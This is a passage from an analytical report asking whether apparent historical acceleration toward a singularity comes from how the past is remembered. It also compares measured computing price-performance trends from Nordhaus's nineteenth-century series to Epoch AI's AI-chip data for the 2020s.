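| 200 | 1300 | 1800 | 100 years |
| 100 | 1400 | 1900 | – |

Each gap between listed events is half the one before, even though events in this history don't become more frequent. The writers have forgotten fifteen of the sixteen events in the oldest span and none of the most recent ones.

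The remembered events also follow the same hyperbola as a real convergence. After an event that is *a* years old, the next one on the list is *a*/2 years old, so the gap is *a*/2 and the milestone rate is 2/*a*. When gaps really halve, the rate is 2/*x*, where *x* is the time left before the convergence date. The only difference is that one formula uses the event's age and the other uses the time left, so the two cases can't be distinguished by the shape of the curve. Korotayev's fit to Modis's milestones has almost the same form, with 2.054 instead of 2.

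Schmidhuber also mentions a variant in which all events more than *n* years old share an amount of memory proportional to 1/*n*. This gives a different curve, though he calls it similar. Each doubling of age would get half as much memory as the more recent one next to it, and the rate of remembered events would fall with the square of their age. The variant would therefore need an exponent of 2, but Korotayev's exponents were 1.003 and 1.01, so the lists fit the equal-memory rule instead.

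### A date that moves with the writer

A convergence date produced by memory would move with the writer, while a real one would stay fixed. In the table, the last gap is 100 years and the ratio is 0.5, so history converges 100 years after the last event. The writers in 1500 and 2000 would therefore each find that it converges in the year they are writing. On Schmidhuber's timeline of human history, someone writing in 1525 could have looked back on slots in 3080 BCE, 520 BCE, 760 and 1400, and the gaps between them would already have pointed to 2040.

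Schmidhuber imagines that historians in 1525 might have seen a different series of events, converging around 1540. Printing reached Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began roughly 24 years after that. Continuing to halve the gaps gives the 1540 date. These historians might also have included events that seemed important to them but that hardly anyone remembers today.

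Modern lists have compressed this period as the rule predicts, giving one entry to what might have looked like three revolutions in 73 years. Modis combines the printing press, the discovery of the New World and the scientific method into a single milestone, and Schmidhuber puts printing, the voyages and the Reformation in one slot.

But the historian of 1525 is imaginary, and Schmidhuber picked the three events knowing what pattern he needed. Three dates are also too few to test a pattern. The historian's followers might have claimed success, since Copernicus published his theory that the Earth moves around the Sun in 1543, only three years after the predicted date.

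### Henry Adams and the year 1921

The American historian Henry Adams made a real forecast of this kind. His essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", dated 1 January 1909, appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, a collection published after his death. Adams compared the history of thought to a substance that changes phase, as water does when it turns to steam. He assumed that each phase lasts for the square root of the number of years the previous one lasted, and calculated as follows:

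1. The Mechanical Phase, which began with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, ran from 1600 to 1900, or 300 years.
2. The Religious Phase before it must have lasted 300 × 300 = 90,000 years.
3. The Electric Phase would last √300 years, which Adams rounded to seventeen and a half, and end in 1917.
4. The Ethereal Phase would last √17.5 years, or about four, and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

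The arithmetic is correct, but the rule has no convergence date. Adams got a limit only because he stopped after the Ethereal Phase. If the phases continued after 1921, they would last about 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1 years, and no later phase would be shorter than a year, so their total length would grow without bound.

The result also depends on the unit of time. The Mechanical Phase lasted 3,600 months, so the Electric Phase would have lasted the square root of that, 60 months, and ended in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay. If the Mechanical Phase is counted as three centuries, the Electric Phase would last about 1.73 centuries, until about 2073.

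Even in years, the dates depend heavily on when the Mechanical Phase ended. Adams thought a physicist might put its end at about 1870, when the dynamo came into use, or want to wait another fifty or a hundred years before deciding. He worked out dates only for 1900 and 2000. The table adds the other two.

| End of Mechanical Phase | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | Limit of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
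| 1870 | 16.4 years | 4.1 years | 1890 |
| 1900 | 17.3 years | 4.2 years | 1921 |
| 1950 | 18.7 years | 4.3 years | 1973 |
| 2000 | 20.0 years | 4.5 years | 2024 |

Adams called the effect of an extra century on the last term negligible. That is true of the length of the Ethereal Phase, but its end moves from 1921 to what he gave as "about 2025". That date is close to the convergence dates that others calculated a century later, but it does not support them, because it comes from assuming that the Mechanical Phase would end in 2000. In every row, the limit falls 20 to 25 years after the chosen turning point, so a writer who believes that the great turning point has just happened will always get a date in the near future.

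Adams thought a later generation might regard 1900 as the sharpest change of direction the human mind had ever made. This judgement has partly lasted, because Modis's table also has a milestone in 1900, which includes electricity. But Adams also compared scientists' dismay at the discovery of radium with the Church's dismay at Galileo, and radium is not in Modis's table.

Scholars disagree about how seriously Adams meant the forecast. Shaddox, in *Adams's Quest for the Unity of Knowledge*, notes that some critics think he did not intend the book to be taken seriously. According to Burich (1987), in *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History*, Adams's major biographers have assumed that he really wanted to apply physical laws to history, although a few historians think he was carrying scientific determinism to an absurd extreme. Adams left open what would happen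 in 1921. Thought might settle into a long stationary period, or people might gain control of cosmic forces.

This table sets his date beside the others.

| Forecast or list | Year written | Convergence date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's imaginary historian | 1525 | about 1540 | 15 |
| Adams | 1909 | 1921 | 12 |
| Modis's list, fitted by Korotayev | 2002 | 2029 | 27 |
| Panov's list, fitted by Korotayev | 2003 | 2027 | 24 |
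| Schmidhuber's computing list | 2003 | 2040 | 37 |

The convergence date has moved along with the date of writing, as the memory rule predicts, but one of the two early forecasts is fictional and the other, Adams's, rests on a single phase length and an arbitrary formula. Modis provides a fairer comparison, because he made two lists in the same way 23 years apart. If the gaps between milestones keep halving, the time left after the last milestone equals the last gap. His 2002 list ends with milestones in 1950 and 1995, which gives 2040, and his 2025 list ends with 1995 and 2023, which gives 2051. The date therefore moved 11 years, about halfway between the zero expected from a real convergence and the 23 expected from the memory rule. This can't settle the question, because the shift depends on a single new milestone.

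Lists compiled in earlier centuries would help more than more lists from today. Schmidhuber makes this point about Kurzweil, whose historians are all contemporary and presumably share the same bias. The same point weakens Korotayev's argument from the agreement between Modis and Panov, who worked at nearly the same time and so would have had the same distorted view of the past.

### What studies of forgetting have found

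Under the memory rule, if important events happen at a steady pace, the share that people remember must be inversely proportional to the events' age, halving each time the age doubles.

US presidents make a good test case because they take office at a fairly steady pace, whereas the true pace of inventions is in dispute. *Forgetting the presidents* (Roediger and DeSoto, 2014) used results from 415 undergraduates tested in 1974, 1991 and 2009. The students wrote down as many presidents as they could on a numbered sheet, each beside the number for his place in the sequence. They had five minutes, according to a later review, *Remembering the Presidents* (DeSoto and Roediger, 2019).

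In all three groups, recall fell in a roughly straight line over the eight or nine presidents before the one then in office. The ninth president before Barack Obama, who took office in 2009, was John F. Kennedy, so the decline covers about half a century. A test of 497 adults in 2014 gave similar results. Roediger and DeSoto predict that by about 2040 people will have forgotten Harry Truman, who left office in 1953, as thoroughly as William McKinley, who died in office in 1901.

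These results are good evidence that the well-remembered part of the past moves with the person remembering it. They fit the details of the memory rule less well, because recall declines in a straight line instead of halving with each doubling of age. Students also remember Abraham Lincoln and the first few presidents well, although under the rule George Washington would be the hardest president to remember. The Psychonomic Society's *Teddy Who?* describes the recall of early presidents as very good in all three tests.

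For recent history, though, a straight-line decline can look much like the rule. Suppose one notable event happens every year, and recall falls steadily from 100 percent for new events to 10 percent for those 45 years old, then stays there. The table shows how many events people would remember from each doubling of age.

| Age of events | Events remembered |
|---|---|
| 6–12 years | 4.9 |
| 12–24 years | 7.7 |
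| 24–48 years | 6.8 |
| 48–96 years | 4.8 |
| 96–192 years | 9.6 |
| 192–384 years | 19.2 |

The numbers stay roughly level for the past century and then start to double. Forgetting of this kind could make the gaps shrink among the last few milestones, which determine the convergence date, but not over thousands of years.

*Who remembers the Beatles?* describes the recent part of the curve as a linear decline in studies of both American and Chinese leaders. *Collective memory for political leaders in a collaborative government system* found that Swiss people also remember recent members of their government best, but that different age groups remember different decades especially well. Two list-makers writing in the same year might therefore favour different recent events because of their ages.

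The students had five minutes to recall names from memory, while historians can consult a library. DeSoto and Roediger found that people recognize presidents more accurately than they recall them, so someone who builds a list from books should forget less than the students did. But whoever wrote those books also had to decide how much space to give each period.

Citation studies avoid this problem by measuring what experts use. Papers of different ages are hard to compare, because some are better than others. *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity in inventors and physicists* (2020) gives the example of the ten most cited papers on quantum gravity from 2010 and the ten most cited from 2018. Both groups came top of their year, but the older papers now get less attention.

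The same paper credits Candia and colleagues with a formula for this decline, the sum of two exponentials:

attention = A·e^(−αt) + B·e^(−βt).

Here *t* is the age of the work and α is much larger than β. In the underlying model, talk about something new fades fast, but some of it leads to written records, which fade slowly. The formula fitted about 485,000 physics papers and 1.7 million US patents better than a single exponential did, and it also worked for songs, films and the online biographies of athletes. Talk dominated for about 5.6 years for music and 20 to 30 years for the biographies.

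Simple exponential forgetting also describes many citation records well. The abstract of "Attention Decay in Science" (quoted in Price 2015, *New Research Article*) reports that citations to a typical paper peak within a few years and then fall rapidly, and that in most cases an exponential fits the fall better than a power law.

Neither a single exponential nor a sum of two can produce the memory rule over the whole of history. An exponential always takes the same time to halve, whereas under the rule each halving takes longer than the last. If forgetting were exponential with a half-life of 50 years, people would remember only one event in a million after 1,000 years. The curves are much harder to tell apart over the few decades that the citation data cover.

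*Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books* (Michel et al., 2011) counted how often books mentioned particular years. Mentions of a year rise sharply when it arrives, then fall quickly at first and more slowly later. Mentions of "1880" took 32 years to drop to half their peak, while mentions of "1973" took only ten. This two-stage decline resembles the curve for papers and songs, but it tracks mentions of the years themselves rather than the events in them.

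The same bias affects rankings of historical achievements by the space they get in reference works. Charles Murray ended the inventories in *Human Accomplishment* (2003) at 1950, partly because reference works give too much space to recent figures whose standing has not yet settled. A list that ended at 1950 would leave out the Web, the Internet and AI, and much of the argument for a convergence in this century depends on them.

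Far more experiments have tested memory in individuals. Radvansky lists the four shapes that the psychologists David Rubin and Amy Wenzel found to fit such data best: a logarithm, a power law, and two curves based on the square root of time. A power law matches the memory rule if its exponent is −1, since the remembered share then halves with each doubling of age. A logarithmic curve doesn't match the rule, because each doubling lowers the share by the same number of percentage points, say from 60% to 50% and then to 40%. Each span is twice as long as the one before it, so older spans would still contribute more events, at least until the share got close to zero.

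None of these studies found the rule, but they do support its general direction. The study of presidents also shows the shift over time that any explanation of this kind depends on.

### Why the date falls shortly after the writing

Taken literally, the memory rule implies that the convergence date is the date of writing. The actual forecasts are 12 to 37 years later, and the delay has several plausible explanations.

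Simple arithmetic can explain why the convergence date falls shortly after the time of writing. Suppose the gaps between milestones halve each time and the last one was 50 years. Counting from the latest milestone, the next is due in 25 years and the convergence date is in 50. Someone who thinks the pattern still holds must be writing before the next milestone is due, so the convergence date is between 25 and 50 years away. It was 37 years away for Schmidhuber in 2003, and 15 for his imaginary historian, whose last gap was about 25 years. This would happen even if the acceleration were real, so a date shortly after the time of writing is evidence of a memory bias only if later writers get later dates.

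Authors also have little reason to publish a date that has already passed, and anyone who got one would probably look for a better list. Adams suggested 1870 as a possible end of the Mechanical Phase but never worked out the resulting date, which would have been 1890. Adding ARPANET to Schmidhuber's computing list also gives a past date, 2008.

The way people forget could also cause the delay. Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting*, proved that an average of many exponential curves can be a power law. To apply this to history, suppose that people forget each event exponentially but at its own rate, λ. Some events fade quickly and others hardly at all. In a simple case, the rates themselves follow an exponential distribution with average *m*. The share of events of age *a* that people still remember is then

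∫ e^(−λa) · (1/m) e^(−λ/m) dλ = 1 / (1 + ma),

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards. If people forget half of all events within 30 years, *m* is 1/30, and the formula becomes

share remembered = 30 / (30 + a).

This is a hyperbola that becomes infinite at *a* = −30, 30 years after the time of writing. A writer in 1909 would therefore place the singularity in 1939, and a writer in 2003 would place it in 2033, although events happened at the same pace throughout. For events much more than 30 years old, the 30 hardly matters, so the share remembered roughly halves with each doubling of age, as Schmidhuber suggested.

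Nobody has shown that historical events are forgotten at rates that follow this distribution, and other distributions would give exponents different from 1. But the calculation removes an obvious objection to the memory explanation, that forgetting should make history converge on the present rather than on a date a few decades away.

### Distortions that are not forgetting

Wishful thinking could also lead people to put the date in the near future, as Schmidhuber, who was born in 1963, warned in his own case. A version of this suspicion is called the Maes–Garreau law. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, collected her colleagues' predictions of when people would copy their minds into computers. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, each predicted date fell at about the time the predictor would turn seventy. The writer Kevin Kelly later defined the Maes–Garreau point as the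 latest date at which a prediction can come true within the predictor's lifetime.

This law was based on anecdotes, and it failed a larger test. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions about AI from a database of 257. The predicted dates varied widely, and many were well before or after the predictor could expect to die. The forecasts in this report are also mixed. Schmidhuber will be 77 in 2040, but Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, and von Foerster's doomsday fell on what would have been his 115th birthday.

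Wishful thinking and memory bias predict different patterns in the dates people choose. If people pick dates they hope to see, a young author should choose a later date than an old author writing in the same year. If memory misleads them, the year of writing should matter more than the author's age. Comparing lists by authors of different ages could distinguish the two explanations, though memories specific to each generation would complicate this.

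Lost records are a separate problem from forgetting. People can't list an event that left no trace, and older events have had more time to lose their traces. This also makes lists thinner towards the past and would make the convergence date shift with the time of writing. Unlike forgetting, the loss is sometimes reversible, because archaeologists can find new evidence. For example, finds of stone arrowheads moved the bow and arrow to a date far earlier than its place in Schmidhuber's timeline.

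List-makers may also split recent history more finely than ancient history, even if nothing has been forgotten or lost. Agriculture arose separately in several regions over thousands of years, but it usually counts as one milestone. Modis's latest list has separate milestones for the Internet and AI, which are 28 years apart. If the length of time an author treats as a single event grows in proportion to its age, the gaps between milestones will shrink towards the present by a constant ratio. Modis's time buckets widen towards the past, which builds in this pattern.

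For events that nobody remembers, such as the appearance of the first mammals, the choice of subject also matters. Lists that cover billions of years mostly follow the line that led to humans, through mammals and primates to hominids, and then turn to human inventions. A different observer would choose other events. Adams imagined an ape of a hundred thousand years ago looking ahead to the human future, which might have seemed to a creature of instinct like "only a few meagre pages" at the end of an enormous library.

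### The Facebook objection

In his 2012 chapter, Modis himself asked whether there might be no acceleration at all on a large scale. He included the passage despite what he calls the vehement objections of the editor. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was just as important as the Internet. Modis asked whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook, or even the Internet, was.

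Modis argued that fewer events stand out in collective memory the further back one looks, and that this alone could explain the pattern in his milestones. The apparent singularity would then not be tied to 2045 or any other particular year. This is the same point as the moving date, though Modis does not mention Schmidhuber's version of it in this passage.

Modis returned to the passage in 2025 and found some truth in it, but gave three reasons for keeping his list. First, the most important events should be remembered even after 700,000 years. Second, his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, and that period is too short for people to have forgotten anything comparable. Third, people recognized the importance of most milestones at once, as with the Internet and AI, or in advance, as with nuclear energy.

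The first two reasons are a fairly convincing reply to the objection that older milestones have been forgotten, because historians are unlikely to have overlooked an invention as important as the steam engine. But the Facebook example illustrates the opposite mistake of including a recent event that later generations will consider minor. This mistake matters more when there are only six milestones, because one doubtful entry has a large effect on the curve.

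Quick recognition isn't much of a guide to what later lists will include either. Adams recognized the importance of electricity and radium at once, but only one of them is on Modis's list. Both judgements must have felt equally safe at the time. Social media did eventually enter Modis's list, as part of the AI milestone.

### Memory bias on top of real acceleration

Evidence that memory distorts the lists is not evidence that the pace of change has been constant. Recent change may really be faster, and people may also exaggerate it. A list reflects both:

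listed events per year = actual events per year × share remembered.

Suppose the actual rate doubles every century, and the share remembered is 30/(30 + a), as above. Between 1500 and 1900 the actual rate rises 16-fold. A writer in 2000 also remembers about four times as large a share of the events from 1900 as of those from 1500, so the list shows a 65-fold increase. The acceleration in this example is real, but it is exponential and has no convergence date, so the date implied by the list comes entirely from how the past is remembered.

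The two effects may reinforce each other. According to the abstract that Price quotes, scientists now forget papers more quickly than they used to, but the rate of forgetting per new paper published has stayed about the same. If people forget old work because new work replaces it, a real increase in output makes them forget the past faster, and the lists will exaggerate the increase.

A single list can't show how much of its pattern comes from real change and how much from forgetting, because many combinations of the two give the same curve. Comparing lists from different centuries would help, as would the methods described in a later section, which avoid hindsight. In a reply published with Modis's 2012 chapter, Kurzweil instead based his case on the number of calculations per second that a constant dollar buys, which he said had been growing for well over a century and was speeding up.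 The speed and price of a computer from 1950, unlike its perceived importance, don't depend on how well people remember it.

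## Measured computing speed and cost since the nineteenth century

Manufacturers, armies and computer scientists have recorded the speed and price of calculating machines for more than a century. Using these records requires choosing which machines and tasks to compare, but not judging which inventions were great. The records show that progress accelerated enormously around 1945 but has not accelerated steadily since. AI chips in the 2020s have gained performance per dollar more slowly than computers did in the 1990s.

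### From clerks to computers

The longest careful series comes from the economist William Nordhaus. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 devices, starting with pencil and paper and ending with the personal computers of 2006. Building such a series takes four steps:

1. Find machines whose speed and price are both known.
2. Convert the speeds to a common unit. Nordhaus set calculation by hand at 1, which means roughly that a person adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80.
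3. Work out what an hour of use costs, including running costs and a share of the purchase price, and remove inflation.
4. Divide the hourly cost by the number of operations the machine performs in an hour.

Suppose a machine costs $10,000. Nordhaus assumed annual interest of 10 percent, annual depreciation of another 10 percent and 2,000 hours of use a year, so owning this machine costs about $2,000 a year, or $1 an hour. If running it costs another $3 an hour and it performs 1,000 operations a second, it does 3.6 million operations for $4, or about $1.11 per million.

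The second step is the hardest, because people kept giving computers new kinds of work. Most early machines could only add, so Nordhaus compared addition times up to about 1944. For the following decades he used instruction counts and formulas that combine arithmetic speed with features such as memory size. For recent machines he used benchmarks, which are timed sets of tasks such as compressing files and playing chess. He then linked these measures into a single series.

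Small errors could build up along such a chain, so Nordhaus checked it directly. A colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer, which was about 470 billion times as fast as a person. The chained index gave 410 billion, which is very close for a chain that spans eleven orders of magnitude.

### The break around 1945

Between 1850 and 2006, computing speed rose by a factor of about 2 trillion, and the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion. Nearly all of this happened after the Second World War. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. In 1946, a Japanese abacus champion still beat the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan in four of five contests.

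Nordhaus estimated how fast the cost of computing fell in each period. The table lists his annual rates, which are logarithmic, so dividing 0.693 by a rate gives the number of years the cost took to halve.

| Period | Annual decline in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | about 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
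| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

The decline in the cost of computing before 1945 is too small to distinguish from zero. Nordhaus's statistical test put the break in the trend at 1944, but the years on either side fit almost as well.

A convergence would require the halving time to keep shrinking. It grew longer with each post-war decade until 1985, then dropped sharply, then rose a little. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown, and only the changes in 1945 and 1985 were statistically clear accelerations. Even if both count as milestones, they give only one gap, of 40 years, which can't show that gaps are shrinking.

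The evidence for an acceleration around 1985 is also weaker than for the one around 1945. Both fall close to dates at which Nordhaus switched measures of speed. The switch can't explain the earlier break, because addition times alone show almost the same growth from 1900 to 1978. The choice of measure matters more for the later period. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar grew by 62 percent a year on Nordhaus's index but by 52 percent on WorldBench, a computer magazine's set of tests. The official US price index for personal computers fell only about half as fast as his in the 1990s and early 2000s. One reason is that a computer had become much more than a calculating device. In late 2005, the processor accounted for $218 of the price of an $809 Dell.

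### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil's chart of computing power has no break in it. It shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, and Kurzweil reads it as one continuous acceleration across the twentieth century. In an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he writes that computing power doubled every three years early in the century, every two years in the middle and every year by the time of writing. He fits the data with the formula

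S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11),

where *S* is the number of calculations per second per $1,000. This is double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The formula gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000.

The doubling time halves about every 57 years but never reaches zero, so Kurzweil's computing curve does not become infinite at any finite date. In the same appendix, Kurzweil works through equations that do, but sets them aside because matter and energy seem to be finite, which makes infinite knowledge hard to imagine.

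He explains the double exponential in two steps. In the first, better knowledge of how to build computers gives faster computers, and faster computers add to knowledge more quickly. If *W* is knowledge and *k* a constant, then

dW/dt = kW,

which is ordinary exponential growth. In the second step, the resources that people devote to computing also grow exponentially, and Kurzweil multiplies the growth of knowledge by them:

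dW/dt = k·e^(ct)·W.

The growth rate is now k·e^(ct), which rises without limit. This assumes that doubling the resources doubles the rate at which knowledge grows, which Kurzweil doesn't test. If larger budgets bring diminishing returns, the growth rate rises more slowly, or not at all.

Kurzweil and Nordhaus disagree mainly about the machines built before World War II. Kurzweil's formula implies that computing per dollar improved about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940, while Moravec's estimate was a thousandfold. In Nordhaus's data, the cost of the typical device fell less than sixfold between the late nineteenth century and the 1940s. Part of the difference may arise because Nordhaus includes running costs, whereas Kurzweil counts only what $1,000 buys.

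The early data are limited. Nordhaus gathered performance data on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered both price and performance reasonably reliable for only 12. Published estimates of the same early machine's speed can differ by a factor of three, which is a large error but much too small to explain the gap between sixfold and 6,000-fold.

The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson agrees with Kurzweil, arguing in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) that neither the Great Depression nor the world wars meaningfully changed the long-term trend. But if Nordhaus's early figures are even roughly right, the trend changed more during the Second World War than at any time since.

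### Four curves through the same records

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested these ideas on six series that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had collected. There is one series for performance and one for cost in each of data storage, data transmission and calculation. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. Nagy and colleagues kept only devices that beat everything before them, so it doesn't matter much if the data omit mediocre machines.

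They fitted four curves to each series:

| Curve | What happens to the doubling time | Convergence date |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Stays the same | None |
| Two-piece exponential | Changes once, then stays the same | None |
| Double exponential | Shrinks by the same percentage every year | None |
| Hyperbolic | Shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero | Yes |

The hyperbolic curve has the form

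y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

where *y* is performance, *t* is time, and α, β and λ are numbers to be fitted. When λ is negative, the doubling time falls by 0.693 × |λ| years every year. With λ = −0.1, for example, a doubling time of two years would reach zero after about 29 years. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential, so the data can reject the exponential by giving a λ clearly below zero.

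The hyperbola, the double exponential and the two-piece exponential all fit better than a plain exponential in all six series, so progress in information technology since the nineteenth century has been faster than exponential. But Nagy and colleagues could not tell which of the three curves was right. They scored each curve with the Bayesian information criterion, which measures how closely a curve fits and subtracts a penalty for every adjustable number. The two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series despite its larger penalty, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four, but the differences were too small to rank the curves with any confidence.

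The hyperbolas did give convergence dates, but Nagy and colleagues considered the margins of error much too wide for the dates to mean anything.

They also did not endorse the two-piece exponential as a forecast, since anyone who allows one change of trend has no reason to rule out another. They did not regard the estimated breaks as technological revolutions. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), a later study of many technologies, found that costs tend to fall exponentially and are partly predictable. The forecast error, on a logarithmic scale, grew with the square of the number of years ahead, so a 20-year forecast has about four times the logarithmic error of a 10-year forecast.

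### How one bend can pass for a hyperbola

A single change in the growth rate can produce very good evidence for a hyperbola. Suppose that performance doubles every ten years from 1900 to 1940 and every two years after that, with no other changes. The table shows the number of doublings since 1900, along with the exponential and the hyperbola that best fit the six values up to 2000.

| Year | Actual doublings | Best exponential | Best hyperbola |
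|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0 | −5 | −2 |
| 1920 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1940 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| 1960 | 14 | 17 | 14 |
| 1980 | 24 | 24 | 22 |
| 2000 | 34 | 31 | 35 |
| 2020 | 44 | 38 | 61 |

The hyperbola fits better than the exponential, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.93, and becomes infinite in about 2030. Someone comparing only these two curves in 2000 would have rejected the exponential and predicted a singularity around then. But the hyperbola would have overestimated performance in 2020 by a factor of more than 100,000.

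The mistake is easy to catch by leaving out the data from before the change. In the invented series, the doubling time is always two years from 1940 onwards, so the acceleration disappears. Nordhaus's real series still shows some acceleration without the pre-war machines. The cost of computation fell by 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64 percent a year after that.

The measured growth doesn't look hyperbolic. On a hyperbola, the doubling time is proportional to the time left before the convergence date, when the curve goes to infinity. A curve that matched the 1.5-year doubling time of the early 1950s and converged in 2040 would need a doubling time of about eight months in 2000 and three months in 2024. Nordhaus's doubling time for 1995–2006 is 1.1 years, and those for recent AI chips are longer.

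### Price-performance in the 2020s

Processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004, but computations per dollar kept improving exponentially, according to MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014). In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) estimated that the cost of computing fell by an average of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2012. He saw a possible slowdown in chip speed over the last decade of that period, but thought that parallel computing and better software had made up for it in many applications.

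The best current figures for AI chips are in *Chip performance per dollar*, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines the sales, prices and specifications of 24 chips. After inflation, performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling time of 1.7 years (90 percent range 1.4 to 2.3). This is slower than Nordhaus's figure for 1995–2006 and close to the pace of the 1950s and 1960s. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, while Nordhaus used timed tasks for modern computers.

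The growth was also uneven. Performance per dollar rose about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100 percent a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An analyst who started the series in 2024 could report a dramatic acceleration that might only reflect the arrival of one product line.

A longer record gives a similar result. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers Nvidia's datacenter chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Performance doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years for 32-bit arithmetic, while release prices doubled about every five years. Performance per dollar therefore doubled about every 2 years for 16-bit arithmetic and every 2.5 years for 32-bit.

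Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain, around 2023. At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, a unit in which one 8-bit operation counts as eight. At that rate, $1,000 bought about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second, less than a fiftieth of the forecast. Even if every bit-operation counts as a full calculation, the total is a seventh of what he expected for a date almost three years earlier. Inflation since 2005 explains less than a factor of two of the shortfall. Kurzweil's formula also requires a doubling time of about 0.9 years by now, so the shortfall is growing.

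The price of using AI has fallen much faster than the price of computing. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Chips that improve 1.5-fold a year can explain only a small part of that decline, so most of it must come from elsewhere, such as more efficient models. The decline benefits users, but the price of reaching a benchmark score belongs in a separate data series from the cost of an operation.

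### Total capacity grows faster, but not ever faster

The world's stock of AI computing power has grown much faster than performance per dollar, because companies have spent far more on chips. According to Epoch AI's sales data, spending on the chips it tracks rose about 16-fold, from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period, so the computing power sold per quarter rose about 40-fold.

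These growth rates therefore measure different things:

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar | 2023–2025 | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2023 | about 6-fold | under 5 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold to date | year to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold | 9 months |
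| Capacity of those chips to run AI agents | year to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold | 5 months |

The quarterly sales figures come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and the figures for all chips sold to date come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Growth in quarterly sales has slowed, whereas a convergence would require it to speed up. If sales had followed a hyperbola that converged in 2040, their doubling time would have shrunk by about an eighth between 2023 and 2025, but it roughly doubled. Growth in the total stock has slowed too. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* put it at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that the stock tripled in 2025. The stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

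However, 2023 was an unusual starting point, because the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush to buy Nvidia's new H100 chips. The slowdown since then doesn't rule out another surge. Epoch AI also sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is still very fast, and the computing power added each quarter is still rising.

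The capacity to run AI agents looks more like an acceleration. Epoch AI measures it by estimating how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model has a long text in memory, which depends on the chip's memory as well as its speed. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, but Epoch AI expects its growth to slow as well, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and the total can't keep growing 4.6-fold a year if the additions grow more slowly than that. Moving from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300 raised each chip's capacity eightfold, but moving to the Rubin generation should raise it only about 2.2-fold.

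Spending on chips can't outgrow the economy forever. If it levelled off and chips kept improving at the present rate, the computing power sold each quarter would grow by only about 49 percent a year. That would still be exponential growth, with no convergence date.

### Performance is not a count of breakthroughs

Even a perfect record of computing performance over time would not show how often breakthroughs happen. A thousandfold improvement could come from three breakthroughs that each made computers ten times faster, or from about 72 refinements that each added 10 percent. If the three breakthroughs were evenly spaced and engineers adopted each one gradually, the two histories could look the same on a chart.

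Nordhaus notes that the huge gains of the three decades before 2007 came from improving existing technology, namely the stored-program design of 1946 and microprocessors descended from an Intel chip of 1971. Schmidhuber could cite this to support his decision to treat fifty years of faster hardware as routine. But the performance figures are equally compatible with calling each new generation of chips a breakthrough.

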